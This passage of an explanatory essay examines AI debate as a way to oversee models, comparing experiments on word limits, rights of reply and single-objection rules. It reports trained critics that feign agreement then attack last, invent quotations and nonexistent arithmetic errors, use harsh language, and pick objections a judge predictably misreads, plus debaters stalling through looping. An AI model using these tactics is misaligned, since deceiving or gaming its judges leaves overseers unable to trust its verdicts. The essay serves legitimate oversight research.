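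In one pair of critiques, the one with a claimed counterexample moved the judge far more than the one without. The problem was to find the average number of steps a token needs to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, wandering at random from the centre. The defender guessed *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which is wrong. One critique called the formula almost certainly wrong but found no input on which it failed, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The other tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the true answer was 4, after which the judge's estimate fell to zero.

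The true answer is 5, made up of one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other arm. The critic had found an input that breaks the formula, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge reached the right verdict, apparently without checking the arithmetic. A critic facing a correct formula could invent a figure just as easily, and the defender would have to work through the calculation to show that it was wrong.

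The same experiments suggest that a judge who notices false objections may trust the critic less. The researchers had switched off the models' private reasoning to save money, so a critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one. By then, they report, the judge was very suspicious of it. This is the manager's problem with the thirty-nine invented faults and the one real fault. In a flood, though, the critic loses trust this way only if the judge notices that its objections are false, which is harder when the critic never withdraws any.

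### A critic that is free to agree

The July critic had to attack to win, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, let the critic read the solution and decide whether to agree with it. They did not train the models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts, compared with hearing from the defender alone, in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. The subjects were programming, logic puzzles and mathematics.

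*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by the same researchers, breaks down the errors for programming and logic. Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented faults. A critic with no special reason to attack therefore seems to pose little threat to a correct answer, which supports the July researchers' view that the reward was part of their problem.

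Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic told it. Some judges stopped checking when they heard a critic. In one pair of OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120B debated and the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged. Among the cases it decided correctly, the judge had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% when it heard only the defender, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic. In the rest, it mostly summarized what the debaters had told it.

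A judge that copies the critic does well only when the critic is right. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall for three pairs of models. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies correctly.

| Debater and judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
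| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Part of the drop may occur because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which the judge would find harder anyway. The debater and the judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often rubber-stamps instead of judging, although their prompts told it to verify the solution itself. A lying critic would easily fool such a judge, and would not need forty objections to do it.

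A commenter objected that this set-up is a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate, and that oversight research needs to test the hostile case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their critic is not adversarial. They plan to train models both under their own rules and in a game where one side must lose. Until they do, their results show how a judge handles a critic's honest mistakes, which is a milder test than handling a critic's attempts to mislead it.

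### Would people fall for the same attacks?

The judges in all these 2026 experiments were language models. Repeated condemnation may wear people down more or less easily, so results from an eight-billion-parameter model may not apply to them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports on 507 human participants, who took part in five versions of the experiment, some judging alone and others in groups. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false.

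Among people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate, the share who were right rose from 41% to 58%. People who heard from a single expert did not improve. Debate did not consistently help language models. When given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain.

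These figures do not show that people are better judges in general, because most of the models started with far higher scores and so had less to gain from a debate. Those models had probably seen the facts in training. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. But Gemma's decline is a reason not to use weak models as stand-ins for people. A protocol that misleads a small model might still help a person, so the July result could overstate the danger to the operations manager.

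The study could also understate the problem. Its debaters had no training in how to exploit their judges, and each had only three turns of at most 100 words. They also spoke simultaneously, so neither could wait for the other to finish and then attack. Each side had its own statement to defend, which left less room for criticism. None of these experiments has yet put a trained critic with the July critic's habits before a human judge, so nobody knows how often people would reject a correct answer under such an attack.

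### Number, length, harshness or the last word?

A critic that gets a correct answer rejected may have raised many objections, written at great length, used harsh language or spoken last. The remedy depends on which of these caused the rejection. For example, a cap on the number of objections would not have stopped the July critic, because it could win with a single late attack. Differences between the experiments help a little to separate the causes.

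| Experiment | Did the critic have to attack? | Who had the last word? | What happened to correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 training runs | Yes, to win | Critic | The judge rejected more of them |
| Arcadia Alignment | Yes | Critic, or the defender where it had a rebuttal | Not measured separately |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Both spoke at once, but the judge read the critic second | Rejections stayed about level in programming and logic |

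The evidence that harshness helps critics win comes from the July transcripts. The weak judge seemed unable to resist emotional language, and the stronger one yielded to it more slowly. But the researchers did not retest the judge with neutral versions of the critiques, so the bare claim that the solution was wrong may have had some of the effect. Arcadia Alignment's critics were also forbidden to hedge, yet adding them made the selected solutions more accurate. Harshness may matter mainly when a critic can learn which kind works on a particular judge.

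There is more evidence about speaking last, though it is indirect. The July critic pretended to agree and then attacked, which it could not have done if the defender had spoken after it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites an earlier experiment which found that judges can favour whichever debater speaks second. In Arcadia Alignment's debates about formal proofs, giving the defender the last word made the judge accept the defender's solutions more often and made the selected solutions less accurate, so a final speech can help a wrong answer too. But in the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the judge always read the critic second and did not start rejecting more correct answers. Speaking last probably gives a critic a chance to mislead the judge, which it will use only if it has a reason to.

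Length alone cannot explain the July result, since every speech had the same length limit. Length does seem to have mattered in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, where a critic without a word limit dominated the game. Arcadia Alignment tested whether its gains came only from the extra text by letting defenders without a critic think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but not on formal proofs. That test controls for total computation but does not show how a longer critique affects a judge.

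There is almost no experimental evidence on whether raising more objections helps critics win. Arcadia Alignment told its programming critics to pick the strongest one to three flaws and never varied the number. The July researchers described critics that repeated a general complaint rather than listing separate faults. A direct test of flooding would need to vary the number of objections while holding the length of the critique fixed, and no such experiment appears to have been published.

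An experiment to test this would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take correct solutions, give the critic 200 words, and have it raise one, two, five or ten spurious objections in the same neutral tone. The defender would always get the same space to reply. Researchers would then compare how often the judge rejects the solution at each number of objections. A matching set of faulty solutions would show whether a judge that resists long lists of objections also misses real faults.

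When the critique's length is fixed at 200 words, ten objections get only 20 words each, so each may be less convincing, which could hide the effect of their number. A second set of debates could keep each objection at 20 words and let the critique grow from 20 words to 200. If rejections rose only in the second set, length would be a more likely cause than the number of objections. If they rose in both, the number would probably matter.

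Two existing tools would help with the measurement. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model break a critique into separate demands and label each one as answered, partly answered, conceded or dropped. The model must ignore who is right, so it could count unanswered objections without deciding the debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives its judges the tournament rule that dropped arguments count as conceded. Running the same debates with and without that instruction would show how much of the damage comes from the rule.

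About 200 debates for each number of objections would usually be enough to detect a rise in rejections from 10% to 20%. These would cost little, since the July researchers paid roughly $2.50 for a training step of 512 debates. Getting a good critic would be harder. A model that is only told to list ten faults may choose poor ones, so researchers would also need to train a critic at each number of objections and let it learn which lists persuade the judge.

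## Do length limits and a right of reply protect the defender?

The simplest way to prevent a flood is to limit how much the critic can say. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that limits of up to 150 words stopped their critic from winning almost every debate. Even with these limits, the critic invented quotations that misled a weakened judge. Letting the defender reply helped that judge but not a stronger one.

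### Google DeepMind's word limits

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is about training AI models on tasks that have no answer key. For these tasks, developers can have one model judge another's answers and use the verdicts as rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model in training then tends to learn which wrong answers the judge will accept. The paper examines whether a critic can prevent this form of reward hacking.

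The experiment used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results. A single model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both defender and critic, with different prompts, and learned from both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

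In the two-turn version, the defender writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times on each debate. The defender's reward is the share of votes it receives, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. With six votes for the defender, for example, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The critic therefore gains from every vote against the defender, even when the solution is correct.

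In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew substantially and soon won on almost all problems. The researchers think the critic exploited the judge's preference for long answers. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that the accuracy of the defender's solutions collapsed. The lack of a learning signal for a defender that loses whatever it writes would explain stalled accuracy better than a collapse. Since one model played both roles, learning to be a ruthless critic may also have made it a worse defender. The researchers mention this risk but do not say that it happened here.

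They then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The prompt stated the limit, and a critique that exceeded it lost some reward for each extra word. If *n* is the number of words in the critique, *L* the limit and *λ* the charge per word, the critic's reward is

(1 − *r*) − *λ* · max(0, *n* − *L*)

so it pays the critic to go over the limit only if the extra words win more votes than they cost. The limit did not apply to the defender's solution, or to the private reasoning that both debaters did before they spoke.

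With these limits, debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdicts alone. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers care more about how accuracy changed after its peak. It stayed near the peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge approved more and more solutions. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

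It isn't clear which limit works best. The researchers report that runs with different limits had similar peak accuracy, and they combine these runs, along with one that used a different critic prompt, into a single result. There are no published figures for the runs without a limit. The prompts also told the critic to name the "single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues, so its instructions covered the number of objections as well as their length. However, it lost reward only for excess words.

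### Were correct answers safer?

Higher accuracy means that the defender wrote better solutions. It doesn't tell us how often the judge rejected a good one, which is what an honest defender has to fear. To measure the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

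Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number it rejects.

The score fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. But it gives equal weight to accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a correct one. With 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, a judge who accepts every correct solution and 20 wrong ones scores 0.65. So does a judge who rejects every wrong solution and 20 correct ones, although an honest defender would lose 40% of its debates before that judge. A stable score rules out a critic that wins regardless of the solution, as happened in the preliminary runs, but it doesn't show how many correct solutions the judge rejected.

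The two-turn version also provides little evidence about rebuttals, because the defender never gets to answer any objections, however many the critic raises. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether long-winded critics mislead a judge than of whether defenders run out of space to reply.

The defender can answer objections in advance. Its prompt included a warning that an opponent would look for any error and that the judge might be less capable than the defender. In one published debate, the defender had to find every *x* for which log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* form a geometric sequence. It found 64 and 1/4 and also checked *x* = 1, where the first term is zero and the usual rule needs care. The critic claimed that the treatment of this case was contradictory and that there might be other answers. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection, partly because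 the solution already contained the necessary check.

The migration plan could likewise explain in advance why timestamps will not shift by an hour. But its author doesn't know which objections the critic will choose, so the plan would have to answer every plausible one, and the operations manager would have to read a much longer document. Answering in advance works better against a critic with a few predictable objections than against one that can invent new ones.

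### What the critic did with 150 words

Early in training the critic often agreed with the solution, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. Another called for the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic behaved the same way under both prompts because its reward was the same.

The critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* often pointed to steps that the defender had skipped. It also nitpicked the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. When it had 150 words, it became more aggressive, used bold type, and occasionally dominated the game, although the defender's accuracy held up. In the blog post, the team recalls critiques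 in capital letters that claimed a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw and demanded a verdict against the defender.

A 100-word limit at least stopped the critic from becoming steadily more successful. The researchers played versions of each debater from different stages of training against each other. The critic improved against a fixed defender for roughly the first quarter of training, then made no consistent progress. The defender improved for somewhat longer.

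The results were worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic now mainly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the defender had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. In a further test, the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge with its single most convincing argument, in at most 150 words. The critic alleged arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the weakened judge believed it. Limiting words or objections therefore does little to protect a defender when the judge will accept one short lie.

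The defender's solutions improved about as much against this lying critic as against the ordinary one. That is enough for Google DeepMind, because the team plans to keep only the defender's first answer after training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and accepts that the critic may lie. As with the July critic, this improvement doesn't help the operations manager, who needs the right verdict on one plan.

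The judge hacking here was still milder than in the July experiment, in which the critic learned to attack in its last turn. Google DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the two-turn version, so having the final word doesn't guarantee that a critic will take over the debate. Longer speeches may explain part of the difference, since the July critic had almost 600 words for each one, about four times the highest Google DeepMind limit. But the models and problems also differed. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that the July model could solve most of its problems before training, which left it less to learn.

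### What a short critique leaves out

The researchers themselves object that word limits prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors. A judge who would have understood a full explanation may then approve a wrong answer.

Some real errors are easy to explain within a length limit. In one debate with a limit of 100 words, the defender had to find the smallest possible value of a product, and its answer depended on a sum reaching its lower bound. The critic explained that no three positive numbers could produce that sum. The judge checked the claim at length and ruled against the defender.

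Other errors take more words to explain. Suppose the website's servers don't all switch to the new database at once. An order that reaches a server that hasn't switched yet will be saved in the old database, after the copying and the last row-by-row comparison have finished. To show that this order is lost, the critic has to connect three steps of the plan, each of which looks fine by itself. It could probably do so in 150 words, but in 50 it could do little more than assert that orders will be lost, which a lying critic would also say.

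More words might not be enough, because an honest critic may correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions well when it gave the verdict itself. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it.

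### Letting the defender reply

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also tests a three-turn version in which the defender answers the critique before the judge decides. The reply has a word limit too. Since the critic speaks only once, it can't pretend to agree and then attack.

The reply helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's MCC held up best in the three-turn version and worst without a critic, and solution accuracy followed the same order. Training under the weakened judge with a reply came close to the accuracy reached under the standard judge without a reply. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage from the extra turn.

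This makes sense if the reply mainly saves the judge work. When the critic invents a quotation, a judge who can reason at length may compare it with the solution and notice that the words aren't there. A judge who has to answer in fifty words probably won't look, so the defender has to point out the fabrication. In one debate with the weakened judge, the critic found no error and only urged the judge to examine the derivative of (ln *t*)/*t*, as if something were wrong with it. The defender replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

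That reply took about 70 words, only slightly more than the critique. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, but it suggests that a rebuttal need not be four or five times as long as the objection, at least when the critic spends its whole speech on one point. The defender is at a disadvantage when objections are both short and numerous, and this experiment did not vary the number of objections.

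The defender also learned bad habits, and its replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than in the two-turn version, and the researchers tentatively count this in favour of longer debates.

A right of reply also helps a defender who is wrong, as in Arcadia Alignment's debates about formal proofs, where the defenders had instructions to answer the critic's claims one by one and concede nothing. Choosing more persuasive replies made almost no further difference to accuracy in any subject. Where a reply helped, the benefit seems to have come from having some answer to the critique, provided the judge could tell a sound answer from a stubborn one.

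The weakest judges may not always gain the most from additional turns. Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked better than hearing a single debater only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind's weakened judge was a fairly capable model with little opportunity to think. A judge who could not follow the mathematics at all might believe whoever spoke last.

### How long should the reply be?

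Equal word limits leave the defender with the same problem on a smaller scale. In the earlier example, an objection takes 25 words and a rebuttal takes 100. If both sides get 150 words, the critic can raise six objections and the defender can fully answer one. If both get 100 words, the critic can raise four and the defender can still fully answer only one.

The defender needs a longer allowance than the critic. If the critic has *W* words, an objection takes *a* words and a rebuttal takes *b*, a complete reply takes

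*W* · *b*/*a*

words. A 150-word critique would therefore call for a 600-word reply, and the operations manager would have 750 words to read. If the critic had 600 words, the reply would need 2,400. Limiting the critic is useful mainly because it makes a complete reply short enough to read.

If the defender then has enough room to answer every objection, it can't blame the word limit for skipping one, and the manager can reasonably hold the silence against it.

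Even if the defender rebutted all six spurious objections, they would still defeat a correct plan about 11% of the time at the earlier error rate of 2% per rebutted objection. Neither Google DeepMind nor Arcadia Alignment tried giving the defender a longer reply than the critique, so these figures rest on the invented word counts.

### Simultaneous final statements

The July researchers suggested another remedy, which they had not tested. Both debaters would write their final statements at the same time, so that neither could respond to the other's.

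Having both sides write their final statements at the same time would not by itself stop a critic from saving its attack. The critic could call the migration plan sound in its first speech, then claim in its final statement that every order will be lost. The defender could only guess at that objection while writing its own statement. The judge would also have to disregard any objection that first appears in a final statement. This additional rule would provide most of the protection, because the critic would have to raise its objections early enough for the defender to answer.

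One advantage of simultaneous statements over giving the defender the last word is that a defender who is wrong would no longer get a closing speech that the critic can't contest. Such speeches may have been part of the trouble with Arcadia Alignment's formal proofs. The judge still has to read one statement first, but randomizing the order would prevent either role from regularly benefiting.

These rules do not give the defender more room to answer objections. A critic can raise forty objections in its opening speech, then use its final statement to list the thirty-two that the defender did not get to.

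### Limiting words or limiting objections?

A program can easily enforce a word limit, but the limit only loosely restricts the number of objections. "Timestamps shift an hour" takes four words, and a critic could fit 37 complaints of that length into 150 words. A judge who expects reasons would ignore most of them, but one who treats unanswered points as conceded would count every complaint the defender didn't answer. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed 250 characters for objections, which leaves room for several complaints this short.

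A limit on the number of objections stops such a list, but the rules must then define what counts as one objection. A critic allowed only one could say that the switch is unsafe because the orders table will lock, the timestamps will shift and the backup will not restore, which gives the defender three claims to answer. Or the critic could say that the plan falls short of professional standards, which is one objection but gives the defender no particular step to defend. Without a word limit, the critic could also argue either objection for ten pages.

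The count can also overstate how many separate objections there are. Arcadia Alignment, which asked its programming critics for one to three flaws, published a critique with three headed sections about a program for choosing machines. The first said that the program's search method could miss the cheapest combination. The second attacked an upper bound that the critic admitted was correct in isolation. The third described a fault in the final step that would matter only if the search had already gone wrong. All three depended on the search method, so one good rebuttal would have answered them. The critic also worked through two numerical examples and reported that the program gave the right answer in both.

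A word limit hurts an honest critic who has one subtle flaw to explain, and a limit on the number of objections hurts one who has many flaws to report. The harm from limiting the number may be small if any serious flaw is enough to reject the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager recognizes each real flaw half the time and wrongly upholds each spurious objection 2% of the time, and that these judgments are independent.

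| Objections allowed | Correct plan fails against spurious objections | Plan with many real flaws fails against an honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 88% |
| 10 | 18% | over 99% |
| 50 | 64% | over 99% |

The honest critic gets most of the benefit from its first few objections, while the danger to a correct plan keeps growing as more are allowed. On these numbers, a limit of three objections is much better than a limit of fifty. If the bad plan has only one flaw and the critic knows where it is, even a limit of one does not hurt the critic. The limit does more harm when the critic has several suspicions and cannot tell which is right, or when the plan has many small faults that matter only in combination.

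Limiting the number of objections also makes a bad plan slower to repair. If the plan has twelve faults and the critic can report three at a time, the engineers need at least four reviews to learn about them all. The company could avoid this by having the manager judge only three objections and giving the engineers the critic's complete list after she decides. The extra objections would not affect her verdict, so padding the list would not help the critic win.

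## What changes if the critic must stand on one objection, or pay to press it?

Even with a limit of three objections, the operations manager has three arguments to judge, and any one of them can defeat the plan. The rules that Barnes and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019 and published in 2020 leave her only one. A critic can list as many objections as fit into 250 characters, but the debate then continues on just one of them, and whoever wins that argument wins the debate, so the defender doesn't have to rebut the whole list. The rule helps the defender less if the judge would believe one well-chosen falsehood. Researchers have also suggested charging debaters for the objections they press.

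### One round under the 2020 rules

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge has to decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The round then has four steps.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four supporting claims, which must fit into 250 characters together with the statement they support.
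2. Both debaters list their objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. An objection can attack a particular claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

If neither side challenges anything, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides based on what she has in front of her.

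In the migration debate, the defender might claim that the move will lose no customer records. The supporting claims are that the copying covers every table, that the two databases stay in sync for a week, and that the row-by-row comparison would reveal any difference. A complaint like "Timestamps shift an hour" takes 24 characters, so the critic can list about ten of that length. The defender challenges each with a single word and then argues about only one. If rebutting one complaint takes 100 words, the defender needs 100 words of rebuttal instead of 1,000.

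In the new round, the critic must also support the chosen objection with two to four claims of its own, which the defender can attack. The critic might say that the new database stores times in a different time zone, and the defender could object that the plan converts them. The only objection that counts therefore gets as many characters as the defence.

Conceding is useful when an objection is true but harmless. Suppose the critic objects that the plan doesn't name an engineer to call at night. If the defender disputes this, it could easily lose, because the plan is slightly more accurate with the objection attached as a note. A sound plan would then fail over a minor omission. If the defender concedes, the note becomes part of its own argument and the debate moves to another point.

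Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that the judge should not assume she would probably have accepted an objection just because the defender conceded it. A debater should challenge an objection only if the debater is more likely to win that argument than to win the debate after conceding. If the defender would win 90% of arguments about a minor objection but 95% of debates in which it conceded the objection, it should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

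By the same reasoning, a debater who is losing has an incentive to try long shots. A critic with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, even one it doesn't believe. Requiring a critic to stand on one objection therefore gives it no reason to be honest when it expects to lose anyway.

### Why one real flaw is enough

An honest critic who has found a real flaw loses little by committing to it. An argument for a wrong answer must contain either a false claim or a step where the conclusion doesn't follow from true claims. Once the critic points to the faulty part, the judge can ignore the rest. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described the argument as a tree, with each claim resting on further claims, and explained that the debaters can check the whole tree by following one path down it.

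By contrast, the defender of a correct answer makes only true claims, so it can respond to any line of objection the critic pursues. In principle, it shouldn't matter to this defender which of the ten objections decides the debate, or whether there were ten or a hundred.

To make this work, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. The judge could then accept any claim both sides agreed on, and any debater caught lying would lose. The researchers expected this to be much easier than weighing two complete cases. Abram Demski questions this assumption. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he prefers a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits, without assuming that either side could have justified it.

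A debater can also be wrong about something that doesn't matter. If the plan's author writes that the copying will take three hours and it takes four, a strict judge could rule for the critic even though no customer record is at risk. One reader of the 2020 rules thought that much would depend on how far judges rewarded debaters for being right about irrelevant points, and expected that anyone shown to be wrong on a point would start arguing that it was irrelevant.

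### Who chooses the objection?

Suppose the critic raises ten objections and only one of them would win if the judge examined it. The critic's chance of winning then depends on who chooses which objection the judge examines.

| Who chooses | Critic raises all ten | Critic raises only the winning one |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 100% | 100% |
| Random draw | 10% | 100% |
| Defender | 0% | 100% |

More generally, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the judge would uphold objection *i* after a debate about it. The critic's chance of winning is the highest *p*ᵢ if the critic chooses the objection, the average if it is drawn at random, and the lowest if the defender chooses. Adding an objection weaker than the rest leaves the highest unchanged and lowers the other two. But when the judge rules on every objection and rejects the plan if it upholds any of them, each added objection gives the critic another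 chance to win. Limiting the critic to one objection therefore removes the advantage of a long list, however the objection is chosen.

Making the critic stand on one objection also removes one reason to squeeze more complaints into the length limit. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, notes that many policy debaters read at about 300 words a minute. It raises the possibility that AI debaters with a limited number of tokens would similarly switch to a compressed language that people don't use. Under the 2020 rules, compression could still help a critic explain its one objection, but the critic couldn't win by fitting in more objections.

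The percentages in the table apply equally to honest and dishonest critics. The winning objection may be a real flaw among nine mistaken suspicions, or a falsehood that fools the manager. In the first case, a rule that lets the defender choose would save a bad plan. An honest critic with one sound objection should therefore raise it alone. If the critic can't tell which of its ten suspicions is correct, even a rule that lets the critic choose gives it only a one-in-ten chance of picking the real flaw.

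The defender's option to concede gives an honest critic another reason not to pad its list. Suppose the critic says the switch will lose orders and also, mistakenly, that it will garble accented names. Under the rules as written, a lying defender could concede the lost orders and challenge only the objection about names. The debate would then continue on the names alone, and the defender would win. The manager might notice the concession when reading the earlier round, but she is supposed to focus mostly on the last one. If the critic had raised only the lost orders, the defender would have had to argue about them or let the manager decide with the admission in front of her.

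Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose the objection. To be conservative, they let the malicious debater choose in their tests. It could pick its own most misleading objection when attacking a correct answer, and the honest critic's weakest one when defending a wrong answer. If the honest debater wins under those conditions, it should also win when the objection is drawn at random. But this method only works for testing the rules, since in real use nobody knows which debater is malicious.

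Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano suggested in *Debate update* that each debater could propose where to continue, with a random draw between the two proposals. In the example above, the critic would propose its winning objection and the defender would propose one of the other nine, so the critic would win half the time, as it would with a hundred objections. Honest and dishonest critics with padded lists would both do better than under a draw from the whole list.

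In an online exchange in 2024, a researcher proposed picking one disagreement at random to debate. In the example, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You argue that energy can't be created, that electricity is a form of energy, that the box has no infinite energy source, and that these claims together rule out endless electricity. The inventor can dispute any number of these claims, but the debate continues on only one of them. Your boss can reach the right verdict without understanding the others.

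If the debate were about whether energy can be created, the researcher would break that claim into more concrete ones, such as how often people have tested the principle. The other participant asked what would happen if nobody could explain to the boss what energy was. The researcher did not think debate had to work in that case, and did not expect such a large gap between the AI systems and their judge. Still, a random draw may select the claim the judge finds hardest to follow. If one of the four claims would confuse the boss and the inventor disputes them all, a quarter of the debates would be about that claim.

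### A critic that knows its judge

Commitment reduces the defender's work, but the manager can still misjudge the one objection she hears. Suppose the critic can think of fifty false objections to the correct plan, and the manager has a 2% chance of wrongly upholding each one. The plan fails 64% of the time if she must rule on all fifty, but only 2% of the time if she rules on one chosen at random.

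But if the critic chooses and can predict her mistakes, it picks an objection that will fool her. The plan then fails whenever at least one of the fifty would fool her, which is again 64% of the time. A critic that recognizes such an objection only half the time, and otherwise picks at random, would defeat the plan in about a third of debates.

How well the critic can predict which objection the judge will misread depends on why she makes mistakes. If she is tired and occasionally misreads a sentence, no critic can know in advance which objection she will misread. Commitment also lets her spend all her time on one argument, so she should misread fewer of them. But if she always gets confused about time zones, a critic that has debated her a few thousand times will have noticed. Making the critic stand on one objection would not have protected the defender from the July critic, which needed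 only one late attack to defeat a correct solution, or the defender before Google DeepMind's weakened judge, which believed a single invented arithmetic error.

Making the critic stand on one objection also means that a single misunderstanding decides the debate, whichever side it favours. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes the opposite design, in which the judge reads one continuous dialogue and evaluates the entire argument instead of a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but thought that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and others would perhaps be impossible.

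Anthropic also planned to train the judge extensively on questions with known answers. Such training addresses predictable mistakes more directly than limiting what the judge hears. But a judge who weighs the entire argument is again vulnerable to flooding, because she also weighs every unanswered objection.

### Faults that no single objection captures

Some bad plans have no step that is clearly wrong. Suppose a migration has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of losing some records. The chance that at least one step loses records is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is too high for most companies to accept. But if the critic must rest its case on an objection to a single step, the defender can truthfully reply that the step has a 95% chance of losing no records.

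The 2020 rules let the critic object to the argument as a whole, so its one objection could be that ten small risks add up to a large one. But to assess this, the manager has to form a view of all ten steps, which is the work that committing to one objection was supposed to save her. A critic with ten invented doubts could make the same objection, and the defender would again have to rebut a list, showing that most of the risks don't exist.

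A plan can also mislead with claims that are all true. Suppose its author correctly says that every table will copy completely, that the two databases will match when the engineers compare them, and that each web server will switch over in under a minute, but wrongly concludes that no orders will be lost. As in the earlier example, an order will still be lost if it reaches a server that switches late. The critic can't win by disputing any of the three claims.

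For such cases, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which overall answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. An honest critic can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. In the migration debate, the critic would accept the three claims and ask what happens to an order that arrives when only some servers have switched. The manager can then examine a specific gap in the reasoning.

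A dishonest critic can also use the question about the overall answer. When every claim in a correct plan is true, that question is the obvious place to attack, and the critic can do so with a vague complaint, such as that the plan is incomplete. The July critic won with complaints of this kind. Under the structured rules, however, the critic would have to support the complaint with specific claims in the next round, and the defender could dispute those. A vague complaint would therefore help the critic for one round at most, provided the judge noticed that the specific claims were false.

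Barnes and Christiano also changed what counts as an objection. Because it is often unclear whether a statement is true or false (their example is "The King of France is bald", since France has no king), debaters under the revised rules argue about which answer to a question is better. Each side asks smaller questions and answers them, and the other side can propose different answers. If the question is whether the timestamps will shift, a critic that doubts them would answer "yes, by an hour". This makes it harder to object without making a specific claim, because a complaint that the plan "falls short" doesn't answer any question about timestamps.

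### Paying to choose where the debate goes

Random selection between the two debaters' proposals created a new problem, which Barnes and Christiano call looping. A dishonest debater could ask the same question again whenever its proposal was selected, and the debate could continue indefinitely without reaching anything the judge understood. A critic of the sound migration plan could return to the timestamps each time, so that the manager never reached a claim she could check.

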